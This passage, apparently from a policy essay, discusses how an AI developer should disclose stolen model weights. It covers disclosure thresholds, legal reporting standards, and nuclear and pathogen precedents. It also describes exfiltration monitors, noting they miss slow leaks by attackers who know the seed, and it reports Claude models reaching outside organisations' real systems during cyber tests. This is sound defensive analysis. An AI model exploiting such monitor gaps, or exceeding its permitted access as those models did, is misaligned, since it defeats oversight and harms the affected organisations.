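If b is 20 per cent, the announcement is worthwhile unless it raises the harm by more than 25 per cent. But if private warnings have already reached the most useful defenders, b might be only 5 per cent, and an increase of just over 5 per cent would cancel the benefit. A developer that has effectively warned software makers and synthesis firms therefore has less reason to go public.

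How many more attackers a public announcement would attract depends heavily on what the thief is doing with the weights. If an intelligence service keeps its copy to itself, new attackers can't buy one. If the weights are already on a public website, people will find them whatever the developer says. The risk is greatest when one or two thieves are quietly looking for buyers, because the announcement would alert potential buyers to the theft. It is greater still if the model can do something that no public model can.

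The developer can reduce the hazard by choosing what to say.

| Fact | Who could use it | What a public statement could omit |
|---|---|---|
| The model exists | Rival developers and people who hunt for unreleased models | Its name, and how far it is ahead of public models |
| It can do something dangerous | People looking for a method of attack | Any biological ability; the details of its cyber abilities |
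| A copy is loose | Buyers | Whether it is for sale, where and for how much |
| The developer can be robbed | Other thieves | How the thief got in, at least until the developer has closed the gap |

A public announcement can leave out the model's biological abilities with little loss to the public, because an ordinary person can't do much to prepare for an unknown pathogen. The cyber abilities are harder to omit, because people need a reason to install updates. Zawahiri's memo also suggests that a developer shouldn't tell the public that its model makes anything easy, since he had noticed Americans saying that biological weapons were easy to make.

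In the day 0 case, if the developer had to make a public statement after two weeks, it could say this:

> Someone copied an AI model from our computers without permission. We have told the authorities and the makers of widely used software. Criminals may use AI to attack out-of-date devices, so please turn on automatic updates today.

Reporters would immediately ask whether the stolen model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer had always answered that question before, they could infer a good deal from a refusal. To prevent this, the developer would have to start refusing to discuss the abilities of any unreleased model before a theft occurred. But a developer that had followed METR's advice and disclosed such models' dangerous abilities would have little left to hide about biology by the time of the theft, so its announcement would do less harm.

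## How certain a developer should be before it warns anyone

How sure a developer needs to be that someone copied its model depends on whom it is about to warn. On plausible figures, a suspicion of a few per cent justifies telling the government, while a public announcement needs a probability of well over a half. In the draft public statement for day 14, the developer states the copying as a fact, which it may never be able to prove. If it waits for proof, the attacks may begin first, but alarming thousands of hospitals over a misconfigured backup would also do harm.

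### Why thefts are hard to prove

Copying weights leaves the original in place, so a developer won't discover the theft by finding them missing. Investigators must rely on records of who opened the files and what left the network, and those records are often incomplete. Companies delete old logs to save storage, and an intruder with administrator access can edit logs or turn logging off. Most outgoing traffic is encrypted, so a monitor may show that 200 gigabytes went to an unfamiliar address without showing what the data contained.

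Employees are harder to catch than intruders because some of them need to access the weights for their work. A researcher who loads the model every morning may leave the same log entries as usual on the day they steal it.

Thieves may also need less time than the size of a model suggests. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a thief who compressed the weights first could smuggle them out over a network in days instead of months. The paper assumes that the developer has a fixed chance, q, of noticing the intruder each day, so a theft lasting T days escapes notice with probability (1 − q)ᵀ. If q is 2 per cent, a 100-day theft has a 13 per cent chance of escaping notice, and a five-day theft has a 90 per cent chance.

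The same researchers favour a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that would identify a leaked copy. A watermark is cheap and could prove a suspected theft, but only if someone finds a copy, and one held in an intelligence agency's data centre may never be found.

Many victims never suspect a breach. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained access to another organisation's real systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that two of the three organisations said they hadn't detected the activity.

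### Checking a model's answers for hidden data

Researchers have made some progress against one method of theft, in which a hacked server could leak weights a little at a time by hiding data in the wording of ordinary answers. The developer can't simply block these answers, because customers are paying for them.

A developer can check its model's responses for hidden data. A language model chooses each word partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the developer reruns a prompt with the same seed on a separate, trusted machine, it should get the same words, but a server that is hiding data will sometimes produce different ones. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) calculate that such checks could slow an undetected theft more than 200-fold. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a server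 that sends out a terabyte a day would then take over 200 days instead of about one.

Honest servers produce mismatches too, because chips round numbers slightly differently. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested four fairly small open models and found at least one mismatch in 41 to 87 per cent of ordinary responses, depending on the model. A single mismatch is almost worthless as evidence, so their monitor adds up the evidence from many responses.

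The monitor starts with a score of 1. After each response, it multiplies the score by a number above 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch, and by a number of 1 or less if it doesn't. The researchers set these numbers so that honest traffic doesn't raise the score on average. Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, then guarantees that an honest server's score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching the alarm threshold of 200, however long the monitor runs. Errors in measuring the normal rate of mismatches add at most another 0.5 per cent, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent.

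The monitor caught every simulated leak when the attacker didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses. But when the attacker knew the seed and leaked slowly, it missed nearly all the leaks on two of the four models over 250 responses. The 1 per cent limit holds only while the prompts, model and software stay as they were when the researchers measured normal behaviour, so a routine software update could set off the alarm. Rinberg and colleagues note that their method flags ordinary bugs as well as thefts. Neither method would detect a stolen backup or an employee copying the weights to a portable drive.

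Suppose 1 server in 1,000 is leaking, and a monitor like this catches every leak but also flags up to 1 per cent of the other servers. Among 100,000 servers, it would raise 100 real alarms and up to 999 false ones. With 999 false alarms, each alarm would mean about a 9 per cent chance of a theft, not 99 per cent. The developer would have good reason to investigate, but it would still have to decide what to tell people in the meantime.

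### What "no weights were taken" can rest on

Two leading developers had to make statements about their weights in October 2026. OpenAI found a recording device hidden in a conference room on 30 September, and the FBI arrested one of its engineers nine days later. The engineer is charged with intercepting conversations, not with stealing a model. OpenAI said it had "no indications of this individual inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights", according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI qualified this with "At this time", and the FBI was still investigating.

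Anthropic made a firmer statement after Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours through other companies' business software. Anthropic said the intruders never reached its model weights, according to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told federal officials about the intrusion.

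There is no public reason to doubt either company. Anthropic's position was easier in one respect, because it knew who the intruders were and which systems they had entered, and it cut off their access the same day it detected them. But it said its monitoring had flagged "some of" Cathedral's activity, which suggests that it missed the rest. It also complained that Cathedral hadn't disclosed all its testing, so it had to rely on its own records instead of the intruders' account. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that Anthropic said it had "no evidence" that anyone else had exploited the same flaws, but the value of that assurance depends on how thoroughly Anthropic looked.

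To support statements like these, a developer would need to know every place it keeps a copy of the weights, including backups and test machines. For each place, it would need a record of how much data left and logs that go back to before the intrusion, stored where the intruder couldn't alter them. If an employee is suspected, it would also want to know whether that person's account could ever open the weights, and what they did on the days when it could. Few outsiders will see these records, but the developer could at least publish what it checked and for what period, or let an independent investigator confirm it.

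A search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a theft by an amount that depends on how good the search was. If the probability was p before the search, and the search would detect a real theft with probability s, the probability afterwards is p(1 − s) / (1 − ps). Suppose two developers each start with p at 10 per cent, and both can truthfully announce that they found no sign of a theft. For the one with excellent logs, and s at 95 per cent, the probability falls to about 0.6 per cent. For the one with patchy logs, and s at 50 per cent, it falls only to about 5 per cent.

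### How sure the law expects companies to be

Laws on other kinds of breach have already had to say how much certainty is enough. None of them gives a percentage.

Under CIRCIA, the US cyber reporting law, the 72-hour deadline will start when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there in November. A company may investigate before it forms a belief, but CISA's commentary on the draft says this should take "hours, not days", according to a legal note on Mondaq. CISA also expects technical experts, rather than executives, to generally make the judgement, which is sensible because executives have more reasons to remain unconvinced. The US Defense Department requires less certainty from its contractors,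 who must report activity that "may have" caused an incident, according to JD Supra.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a company 72 hours to report a personal data breach after becoming "aware" of it. European regulators consider a company aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised the data, and they allow a short investigation first. NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, requires an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. The company has to be aware of the incident, but it only needs to suspect that someone caused it on purpose. It must then send a fuller report within 72 hours and normally a final one within a month.

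Under the US rule on health data, if someone gains unauthorised access to patients' records, the law presumes a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the data was compromised. The hospital has to consider how sensitive the records were, who gained access, whether that person acquired or viewed them, and how far it has reduced the risk since.

| Standard | What the company must have | First deadline | Whether the same test would be met on day 0 |
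|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department | An incident that may have occurred | 72 hours | Yes |
| Health-data rule | Unauthorised access, unless compromise is improbable | 60 days at most | Yes, if someone reached the weights |
| NIS2 | Awareness of a significant incident; suspicion is enough for its cause | 24 hours | Yes, if the break-in is serious in itself |
| CIRCIA | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Probably, after some hours of analysis |
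| GDPR | Reasonable certainty | 72 hours | Probably not yet |

The health-data test would suit stolen weights best, although its deadline is far too long. If a developer had to report a theft only when it had reason to believe one had happened, poor logs would leave it with less to report. If the law instead presumed that an intruder who reached the weights had copied them, poor logs would count against the developer, giving it a reason to keep better ones. However, the presumption wouldn't help when an employee who was allowed to open the weights might have taken them home, because it applies only after unauthorised access.

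Each of these tests also sets only one level of certainty for a given message. A developer that might warn several audiences needs a way to set a different level for each.

### When to widen a warning

Suppose a developer is considering whether to tell more people. Let p be the probability that the theft is real, B the extra loss that the wider warning would prevent if it is, and C the extra cost of sending it. The developer pays C whether or not anyone stole the model, but the warning prevents a loss only if someone did. So it should widen the warning when

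p × B > C, or equivalently, when p > C / B.

Some costs of a warning arise only if the theft is real, mainly the harm from alerting the thief. These should be subtracted from B rather than included in C. If H is the expected size of that harm, the developer should widen the warning when p × (B − H) > C. If H is larger than B, the developer shouldn't widen the warning even if it is certain of the theft.

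The table gives an invented example, in millions of dollars. Loss prevented and cost are cumulative, so the figures for a public announcement include those for the private warnings before it. Loss prevented is net of any harm from alerting the thief.

| Audience | Loss prevented if the theft is real | Cost | Extra loss prevented | Extra cost | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 50 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 2% |
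| Limited circle as well | 200 | 10 | 150 | 9 | 6% |
| Public as well | 300 | 70 | 100 | 60 | 60% |

A developer should tell the government once it sees a 2 per cent chance that the weights have been stolen, because doing so has few downsides. It should tell software makers and synthesis firms at 6 per cent, because warning them has modest downsides and they can prevent much more harm. A public announcement prevents some further harm, but it makes many people do extra work and may lead to lawsuits and a fall in the share price, so the developer should be more certain before making one.

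Suppose p is 30 per cent on day 0, when the developer has signs of a theft but no proof. Telling only the government is worth 0.3 × 50 − 1, or 14. Also telling the limited circle raises the value to 50, but telling the public as well lowers it to 20. The developer should therefore warn the government and the limited circle, but not the public.

A developer should compare a public announcement with private warnings, because most of the announcement's benefit comes from people whom the developer could have warned privately. It could easily make the mistake of comparing the announcement with silence instead. The announcement would then look worthwhile at any probability of theft above 23 per cent, since it causes 70 units of harm and prevents 300 if the theft is real.

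Under these thresholds, the developer in the earlier example whose monitor raised an alarm, with a 9 per cent chance of theft, should tell the limited circle if it can't quickly find an innocent explanation. The developer with patchy logs, whose search found nothing but left a 5 per cent chance, should still tell the government, even though it could honestly tell reporters that it had found no sign of theft.

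### What happens when the numbers change

The thresholds depend only on the ratio of cost to loss prevented, so doubling every figure doesn't affect them, but changing only some of the figures can shift them substantially.

| Change to the example | Threshold for the limited circle | Threshold for the public |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 60% |
| The model is so dangerous that warnings prevent ten times as much loss | 0.6% | 6% |
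| Outside defenders do only a fifth as much with a warning | 30% | Never |
| The thief has started selling copies, so telling the public prevents an extra 300 instead of 100 | 6% | 20% |
| The police may recover the copy, and alerting the thief would cost 100 | 7% | Never |

"Never" means the extra harm would exceed the extra benefit even if the theft were certain. In the last row, a warning to the limited circle has a 20 per cent chance of reaching the thief, while an announcement is certain to.

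Telling the government does little harm in any of these cases, and a modest suspicion is usually enough to justify warning the most useful defenders. The third row is the main exception. Given the experiments with security warnings, it is realistic for hospitals, but less so for browser makers, who can act on the flaws the developer sends them. The threshold for a public announcement is too sensitive to the assumptions for 60 per cent to serve as a general figure.

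A developer that looked after its own interests would also set different thresholds, because it would bear much of the harm from a warning, while most of the loss prevented would be other people's. If it counted only a tenth of that loss, it would tell the government at 20 per cent instead of 2 and the limited circle at 60 per cent instead of 6, and it would never tell the public. It could stay silent for too long without lying about p. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to set the thresholds, preferably before a theft.

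### Waiting for better evidence

The rule so far leaves out the option of waiting, which often lets the developer learn more. Suppose p is still 30 per cent, and the extra 150 that the limited circle could prevent shrinks by 5 for each day of delay. Warning the circle today is worth 0.3 × 150 − 9, or 36. If an analysis would show in two days whether the theft was real, the developer could wait and warn the circle only if it was. That is worth 0.3 × (140 − 9), or about 39, so waiting is slightly better. If the analysis took a week, waiting would be worth about 32, so the developer should warn the circle now.

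Waiting two days would be justified only if the analysis was likely to give a clear answer. If it had an even chance of being inconclusive, waiting would have almost no advantage. Investigations of copied files often end without a clear answer, so a developer that wants to wait should be able to name the test it is waiting for and the day it will have the result. It should also tell the government in the meantime, because officials may have the missing evidence.

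### False alarms and corrections

A developer that warned the limited circle every time p reached 6 per cent would be wrong about 16 times for each time it was right. The recipients would soon stop taking its warnings seriously, much as clinicians remembered public health messages less well when they received more of them. This harm arises only when the theft isn't real, so it is multiplied by 1 − p. If each false alarm did a further 20 units of harm by damaging trust, the developer should warn the circle when 150p > 9 + 20(1 − p), which raises the threshold from 6 to 17 per cent.

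The developer can limit that damage by stating how sure it is. The sample message to browser makers in the running example began, "Someone probably copied the weights." If p is 30 per cent, "probably" is an exaggeration, and the message should put the chance at perhaps one in three. The engineers are used to uncertain reports and can decide for themselves whether to work through the weekend. The developer should also match its requests to the probability. A weak suspicion is enough to justify asking people to install an update, which is worthwhile even if nobody stole the model, but asking a hospital to disconnect its remote access for a month needs much stronger evidence.

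NIS2's sequence of an early warning, a fuller report and a final report would work well here, with shorter gaps between them. In the first message, the developer could state what it suspects, roughly how likely that is, one or two precautions, and when it will send the next update. It would then send that update on time even if it had learned nothing new, so that recipients wouldn't have to guess why they hadn't heard from it.

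Some updates will correct earlier statements, and a correction can make an incident look more or less serious. Fireworks AI's first bulletin reported no sign of leaked model data, but a month later the company revised its account to include unfinished models. Anthropic's July post about break-ins by its own models promised an update if details changed, and a wider search of 481 million transcripts later raised the number of cases from three to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. An early reassurance is riskier than an early warning in this respect, because people who have relaxed may not read the correction. Until a developer has finished its search, it would do better to say which systems it hasn't checked than to offer reassurance.

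If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the developer should tell everyone it warned, through the same channels, and list the precautions they can now drop. It should also explain what the suspicious transfer really was, because engineers who spent a weekend responding to a misconfigured backup will want to know that before they respond to another warning.

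## What the rules for lost pathogens and nuclear material show

A US laboratory that discovers a vial of anthrax bacteria is missing must tell the government immediately, even if nobody has fallen ill. A company that discovers a theft of plutonium must report it within one hour. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a developer doesn't have to report stolen weights until they have led to a death or injury. The older rules are a strong precedent for reporting a weight theft early, but a weaker one for warning the people at risk, because most leave that decision to officials.

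### A missing vial

The US government calls the pathogens and toxins it controls most tightly "select agents". They include the anthrax bacterium and the African swine fever virus. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of theft, loss, or release* (2005), a laboratory that discovers a theft or loss has to do three things:

1. Immediately tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service, by phone, fax or email. The laboratory names the agent and estimates how much has gone, when, and from which room.
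2. Immediately tell the appropriate federal, state or local police.
3. Send the regulator a completed form within seven days.

The laboratory must report even if it has already found the vial or identified the culprit. This makes sense for pathogens, because a thief could have grown more from the vial before it was recovered. Federal guidance also asks laboratories to report when they aren't sure that anything is missing. After a release, such as a spill that exposes a worker, the rule requires a call to the regulator but not to the police.

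Nobody outside government has to be told about these incidents, although a laboratory's own emergency plan may require a call to a public health agency. Congress gets a yearly count, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021). For 2024 the program reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases among 230 registered organisations. One of the nine missing items was later found, and the other eight losses were record-keeping errors. None of the releases caused illness or death, or spread beyond a laboratory. The figures for 2019 were similar, with no thefts, 13 losses and 219 releases, according to the campaign group Judicial Watch.

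The 2024 reports averaged little more than one per organisation, and almost all involved harmless incidents. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an equally strict rule for stolen weights would be unlikely to overwhelm a state office, even if most reports were false alarms.

The absence of thefts is less reassuring than it looks, because someone allowed to work with dangerous bacteria can grow more from a tiny sample without changing the number of vials in the freezer. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from an Army laboratory scientist who had this kind of access and who died before any trial.

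### An hour for a gram of plutonium

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports of loss or theft or attempted theft or unauthorized production* (1987), anyone licensed to hold a gram or more of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235 must phone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within an hour of discovering a loss, theft or attempted theft. The deadline doesn't apply to "inventory difference quantities", the gaps between a plant's measured stock and its records.

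The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of physical security events* (2023) sets further deadlines for nuclear plants and the more sensitive stores of material.

| What has happened | Time allowed to tell the NRC |
|---|---|
| An attack is under way or imminent | 15 minutes |
| There is "reason to believe" that someone has stolen nuclear material, or has tried or threatened to | 1 hour |
| An unauthorised person has entered a protected area, or tried to | 4 hours |
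| An uncorrected security weakness could let someone in unnoticed | 8 hours |

A company under attack may call the local police before it notifies the regulator. It must phone the regulator again if it learns something significant, and it normally sends a written report within 60 days. If the alarm was false, the company can withdraw its report by phone, as long as it explains why. This makes it much easier to report on weak evidence, and an AI developer that found an innocent explanation for a suspicious transfer would want the same option.

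Some sites must also report suspicious behaviour, such as a stranger watching the plant. The company calls the local police, then the FBI, then the NRC, and finally, if an aircraft is involved, the nearest air traffic control tower. The controllers are among the few people notified under these rules mainly because they can act on the danger.

Sites under international safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material, must report even earlier. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special reports* requires them to phone the NRC immediately if an unexpected change in containment has made unauthorised removal possible, even if no material is known to be missing.

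Separate rules cover the radioactive sources that hospitals and industrial firms hold. If an intruder steals or tries to steal one of the more dangerous kinds, the owner must call the local police immediately and the NRC within four hours. For other lost or stolen material above a set quantity, the owner must phone the NRC immediately if it appears that people outside the site could be exposed. A source in a stolen van meets that test even if its container is still closed.

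None of these rules requires the owner to call a hospital, a scrapyard or the neighbours. Officials can make those calls, and they can send their own specialists and radiation detectors.

### Telling other countries

Article 5 of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material comes closest to a duty to warn. After a theft of nuclear material, or a credible threat of one, a state must take appropriate steps as soon as possible to inform other states that appear to it to be concerned, even if nobody has been hurt. By comparison, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies only to accidents that release radioactive material.

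The state that lost the material decides which other states are concerned, so it could leave one out. But it can't easily justify that by citing secrecy, because Article 6 requires states to protect information they receive in confidence under the Convention. In effect, the Convention provides for warnings among a limited group of governments.

The Convention covers plutonium and uranium, but governments also warn one another about less dangerous materials. After thieves in Houston stole a gauge containing two small radioactive sources, the NRC alerted Mexico, according to Vanguardia's *Alerta EU a Coahuila por fuentes radioactivas robadas*. Mexican officials thought the gauge was unlikely to cross the border but still warned the states where it might turn up.

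The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also runs a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material has been out of official control. States report to it voluntarily. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it held 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025, of which 359 were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. The intent behind another 1,120 was unclear. The total includes 730 thefts and attempted thefts. About 400 of these happened during transport, and in more than 59 per cent of those cases the material has not been recovered.

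That figure is discouraging for investigators who hope to recover every copy of a stolen file. It may overstate the difficulty, since police probably don't search hard for a small industrial gauge. But radioactive material can also be easier to find than a file, because it sets off detectors.

The yearly totals depend heavily on who reports. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 the year before, but Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) attributes the rise to late reports of older cases. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported any incidents. The IAEA (2025) classed three of the 147 incidents reported in 2024 as probably related to trafficking or malicious use.

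Only participating states have full access to the database, while Interpol and a few other international bodies have limited access. Scrap dealers are among the people most likely to come across a stolen radioactive source, and they have to rely on their governments to tell them about it.

### Goiânia, 1987

Around the end of 1985, a private radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, moved and left behind a treatment machine containing caesium-137. The clinic's licence required it to notify the licensing authority, but it didn't, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1988). The old building was later partly demolished with the machine still inside.

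In September 1987 two scrap collectors took the machine apart and broke open the capsule inside. The powder glowed blue and fascinated their relatives and neighbours. According to RT Medical's *The Goiânia Radiological Accident with Cesium-137*, people spread it through several neighbourhoods over two weeks. Four people died. The authorities evacuated whole blocks and screened residents for contamination in a stadium. They learned of the danger only after a scrapyard owner's wife noticed that people around her were falling ill and took some of the material to a health office.

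A duty to report thefts on discovery would not have helped here, because nobody who understood what the machine was knew it was missing. Nearly two years earlier, the clinic had failed to tell the authority that it was leaving the machine behind. A developer could make a similar mistake when it closes a data centre or stops using a hosting company, and a thief could plausibly steal a forgotten backup of the weights. A rule on weight theft would therefore work better alongside a duty to list every copy and record what happened to the old ones.

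A one-sentence warning, such as "This is radioactive, so keep away and call this number", would probably have saved lives in Goiânia. A warning that short about a stolen model would protect hospitals much less.

### Mexico, 2013

The Mexican theft was an armed robbery of a truck carrying an old cancer-treatment machine from a hospital in Tijuana to a waste store near Mexico City. The driver had stopped for the night at a petrol station. The machine contained cobalt-60 with nearly twice the radioactivity of the Goiânia source. Without shielding, a source of this class would probably kill someone who stayed close to it for a few minutes to an hour. The IAEA's *The Radiological Incident in Hueypoxtla* (2022) gives the sequence of events.

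| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 December, about 02:00 | Robbers take the truck |
| 2 December, 08:13 | The transport company tells the nuclear regulator |
| 2 December, 13:00 | Officials send eight state governments a bulletin with the hazards, advice for responders and the public, and telephone numbers |
| 2 December | A scrap dealer buys the truck, and five people at the scrapyard take the machine apart |
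| 3 December, early morning | People from the scrapyard dump the source in a field near the town of Hueypoxtla |
| 3 December | Mexico notifies the IAEA and issues a press statement |
| 4 December, afternoon | Police find the empty machine and then detect radiation in the field |
| 10 December | A police robot puts the source in a shielded container |

The IAEA credits public information with warning the people who had the machine, who immediately got rid of it, and with prompting a resident who found the empty shielding to contact the authorities.

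The timing makes the first benefit doubtful. They dumped the source in the early hours of 3 December. The press statement was issued that day, but the account gives no hour, so it may have come afterwards. News may have leaked out of the eight state governments the evening before. But one of the people dismantling the machine, a 16-year-old, had become dizzy and started vomiting, which could have frightened the others even without press coverage.

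The second benefit is more convincing, though the police were already in the area because the army had told them about a truck like the stolen one. A farmworker approached the police about a metal object in his yard, which turned out to be the empty machine.

The same man was the worst injured. He had watched people throw the parts away and gone to look. He picked up the source, which felt hot, carried it on his shoulder and hid it under straw about 15 metres away. Doctors later found radiation injuries on his shoulder and leg. If a warning did persuade the scrapyard to dump the source, it helped leave a lethal object where he could find it, which is a reason to tell people what to do with a dangerous object as well as what it is.

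The comparison with Goiânia makes the Mexican authorities look slightly better than they should, because their source stayed in one piece, whereas the caesium in Goiânia was a powder that people carried home on their hands and clothes. Still, the Mexican regulator knew what was missing within about six hours of the theft, and searchers found it in two and a half days.

Officials improvised much of the response because Mexico had no national plan for radiation emergencies and no standing arrangements for instructing the public. When officials went to answer villagers' questions on 4 December, the crowd became restless and the police had to lead the officials away. Mexico has still continued to warn the public about thefts, sometimes faster. The public learned of a later theft in Salamanca just over two hours after the regulator reported it, according to Vallarta Daily's *Jalisco and six states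 issue an alert for theft of a radioactive material*. DW describes an alert across nine states for stolen iridium-192.

### What changes when the stolen thing is a file

In Mexico, the thieves apparently wanted the truck. Anyone who learned what it carried had a strong reason to get rid of the cargo, since keeping it could kill them. News that a stolen model is good at designing toxins would have the opposite effect, because the weights can't hurt the person holding them and would fetch a higher price. The success in Mexico is therefore poor evidence that a stolen model's abilities should be described in public.

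Public warnings about radioactive sources also bring more people into the search. Mexican teams drove with radiation detectors, first within 5 kilometres of the petrol station and then within 10, and residents could look out for a truck. Detectors can't find stolen weights, and an ordinary person wouldn't recognise the server that holds them, so requests for help with the search should go to cloud providers and model-hosting sites.

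Officials chose whom to warn partly by distance. A stolen truck can travel only a limited distance in a morning, so Mexico warned eight state governments first. Article 5 of the Convention depends on a similar judgement about which countries are concerned. Someone can send stolen weights to another continent within hours, so by that reasoning every country would be concerned at once. A government would instead have to choose whom to warn based on what the model can do. If the model is best at attacking a particular browser, the government should warn the browser's maker first, wherever it is based.

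A radiation alert also has a natural end. Mexico lifted its alert once police had found the empty machine and knew roughly where the source was. After a weight theft, police could seize a drive and still not know whether the thief had made another copy, so the developer would need some other reason to end its alert to hospitals. It could do so when publicly available models can do the same things, because the stolen copy would then add little to the danger. Defenders would still need precautions against the public models, but not separate alerts about the theft.

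Model weights are more like pathogens than plutonium, because a thief can multiply them and leave the original in place. The select agent rules require a laboratory to report a missing vial even after recovering it, and a similar rule would suit weights well. A developer that catches an employee at the door with a drive and gets it back might consider the matter closed, even though the employee could have copied the drive the night before.

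### Reports that don't depend on a loss

A rule that requires a report only once a loss is discovered would be nearly useless for weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. The nuclear rules have triggers that would work better. A company must report when an unauthorised person enters a protected area, or when a weakness could let someone in unnoticed, even if it has not checked whether any material is missing. Under an equivalent rule, a developer would have to report whenever someone without permission reaches the systems that store the weights, or whenever it finds that the logs that would reveal a copy have been switched off.

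The signs of copying on day 0 would very probably count as "reason to believe" that a theft had occurred, so if the nuclear rule applied to model weights, the developer would have an hour to phone the government. If the suspicious transfer turned out to be a backup, the developer could withdraw the report the next day.

The one-hour deadline works partly because the NRC has an operations centre to take the call. The NRC also has power over the companies that must report, because they need its licence. Mexico's regulator fined the transport company and cancelled its licence after the robbery, although for breaking security rules and not for reporting late. AI developers don't need a licence to train a model, and a state office that is closed at night would gain little from a report at midnight. A deadline of a day might be more realistic until some agency has staff on duty at all hours to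 take reports.

### Who makes the second call

Most of these rules are fair precedents for confidential reporting. They require the owner to tell the government at once and let officials decide who else should know. Mexican officials decided to tell almost everyone, but US rules would have let a regulator tell only the police.

This arrangement suits radioactive material better than model weights, because the government employs many of the people who can deal with the danger. Police, soldiers, a nuclear research institute and a state power company all helped to find or recover the Mexican source. After a theft of model weights, the most useful defenders would mostly be private companies, and a warning shared only among officials would reach few of them. A law that copied the one-hour call would therefore need a second step to pass the warning on to those companies.

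Article 5 is the best template for that step, because it puts the duty on the government and applies before any harm occurs. An equivalent for weights could require an agency that receives a credible report to inform the defenders who appear to be affected, in confidence and as soon as possible. It would also need a deadline, such as the two-week limit on silence, and a list of defenders drawn up in advance. The duty would have to apply across borders too, since no similar treaty covers model weights.

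## Whether companies disclose breaches without being compelled

A US AI developer whose stolen weights haven't yet hurt anyone can mostly choose whom to tell, whereas a laboratory that loses a vial of anthrax must report the loss to the government. The best-known corporate breaches suggest that executives who can choose whether to disclose often stay silent until someone else is about to expose them. Some companies have disclosed breaches honestly, though, and others were late because they didn't know what had happened on their own computers.

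### Yahoo warns 26 people

In August 2013, in one of two large thefts from Yahoo, intruders took names, email addresses, birth dates and scrambled passwords from all of the company's roughly 3 billion accounts. Yahoo said it didn't know about this theft until November 2016, when law enforcement showed it some of the data. It announced the theft the next month, saying 1 billion accounts were affected, and corrected the number to 3 billion in October 2017.

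In late 2014 hackers working with Russian intelligence officers took similar data on more than 500 million Yahoo accounts. This time Yahoo's security staff knew within days that the hackers had taken what the staff called the company's "crown jewels", and they told senior managers and lawyers. Yahoo consulted law enforcement and warned 26 users the hackers had singled out. It did not tell the other users until September 2016, about 21 months later.

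Yahoo's message to those 26 people was a limited-circle warning, and a bad one. It went only to the hackers' apparent targets, although all 500 million users could have protected themselves by changing their passwords. Nobody outside the company checked that choice or set a date for telling the other users.

Yahoo had meanwhile agreed to sell its main business to the telecoms company Verizon for $4.83 billion, and had assured Verizon in the contract that it knew of no significant breach. Verizon learned of the 2014 theft about two days before the public did, and later cut its price by $350 million. The SEC fined what was left of Yahoo $35 million in 2018 for misleading investors, and shareholders won an $80 million settlement.

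These sums give a rough idea of whether concealment made financial sense. Suppose disclosure costs a company D, and being exposed after concealing a theft costs it D plus a penalty P. If the probability of exposure is q, concealment costs q(D + P) on average, which is less than D when q is below D / (D + P). If D is $350 million and P is $115 million, a company that considered only money would have disclosed the theft only if it thought exposure was at least about 75 per cent likely.

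The real threshold was probably lower, because Verizon may have cut its price partly to punish the delay. Yahoo's chief executive also lost her bonus, and its top lawyer resigned. Even so, the SEC's fine alone was far too small to make disclosing the breach cheaper than hiding it.

### Uber pays the hackers

In November 2016 two hackers emailed Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, to say that they had copied its data. They had details of 57 million riders and drivers, including the driving licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers. Ten days earlier, Sullivan had testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating Uber's security after a previous breach.

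Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty, a programme that rewards researchers for reporting flaws. In return, the hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Travis Kalanick, the chief executive, knew about the payment, but Uber didn't tell the FTC, the police or the drivers. According to prosecutors, the hackers later broke into other technology companies.

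Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick in 2017. Sullivan gave Khosrowshahi a summary of the incident after removing details of the stolen data. Khosrowshahi ordered an outside investigation, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach on 21 November 2017, a year after the hackers' email. Uber had already told SoftBank, which was negotiating a large investment in the company. Yahoo had also told a company that was about to pay it a large sum before it told the people whose data it had lost.

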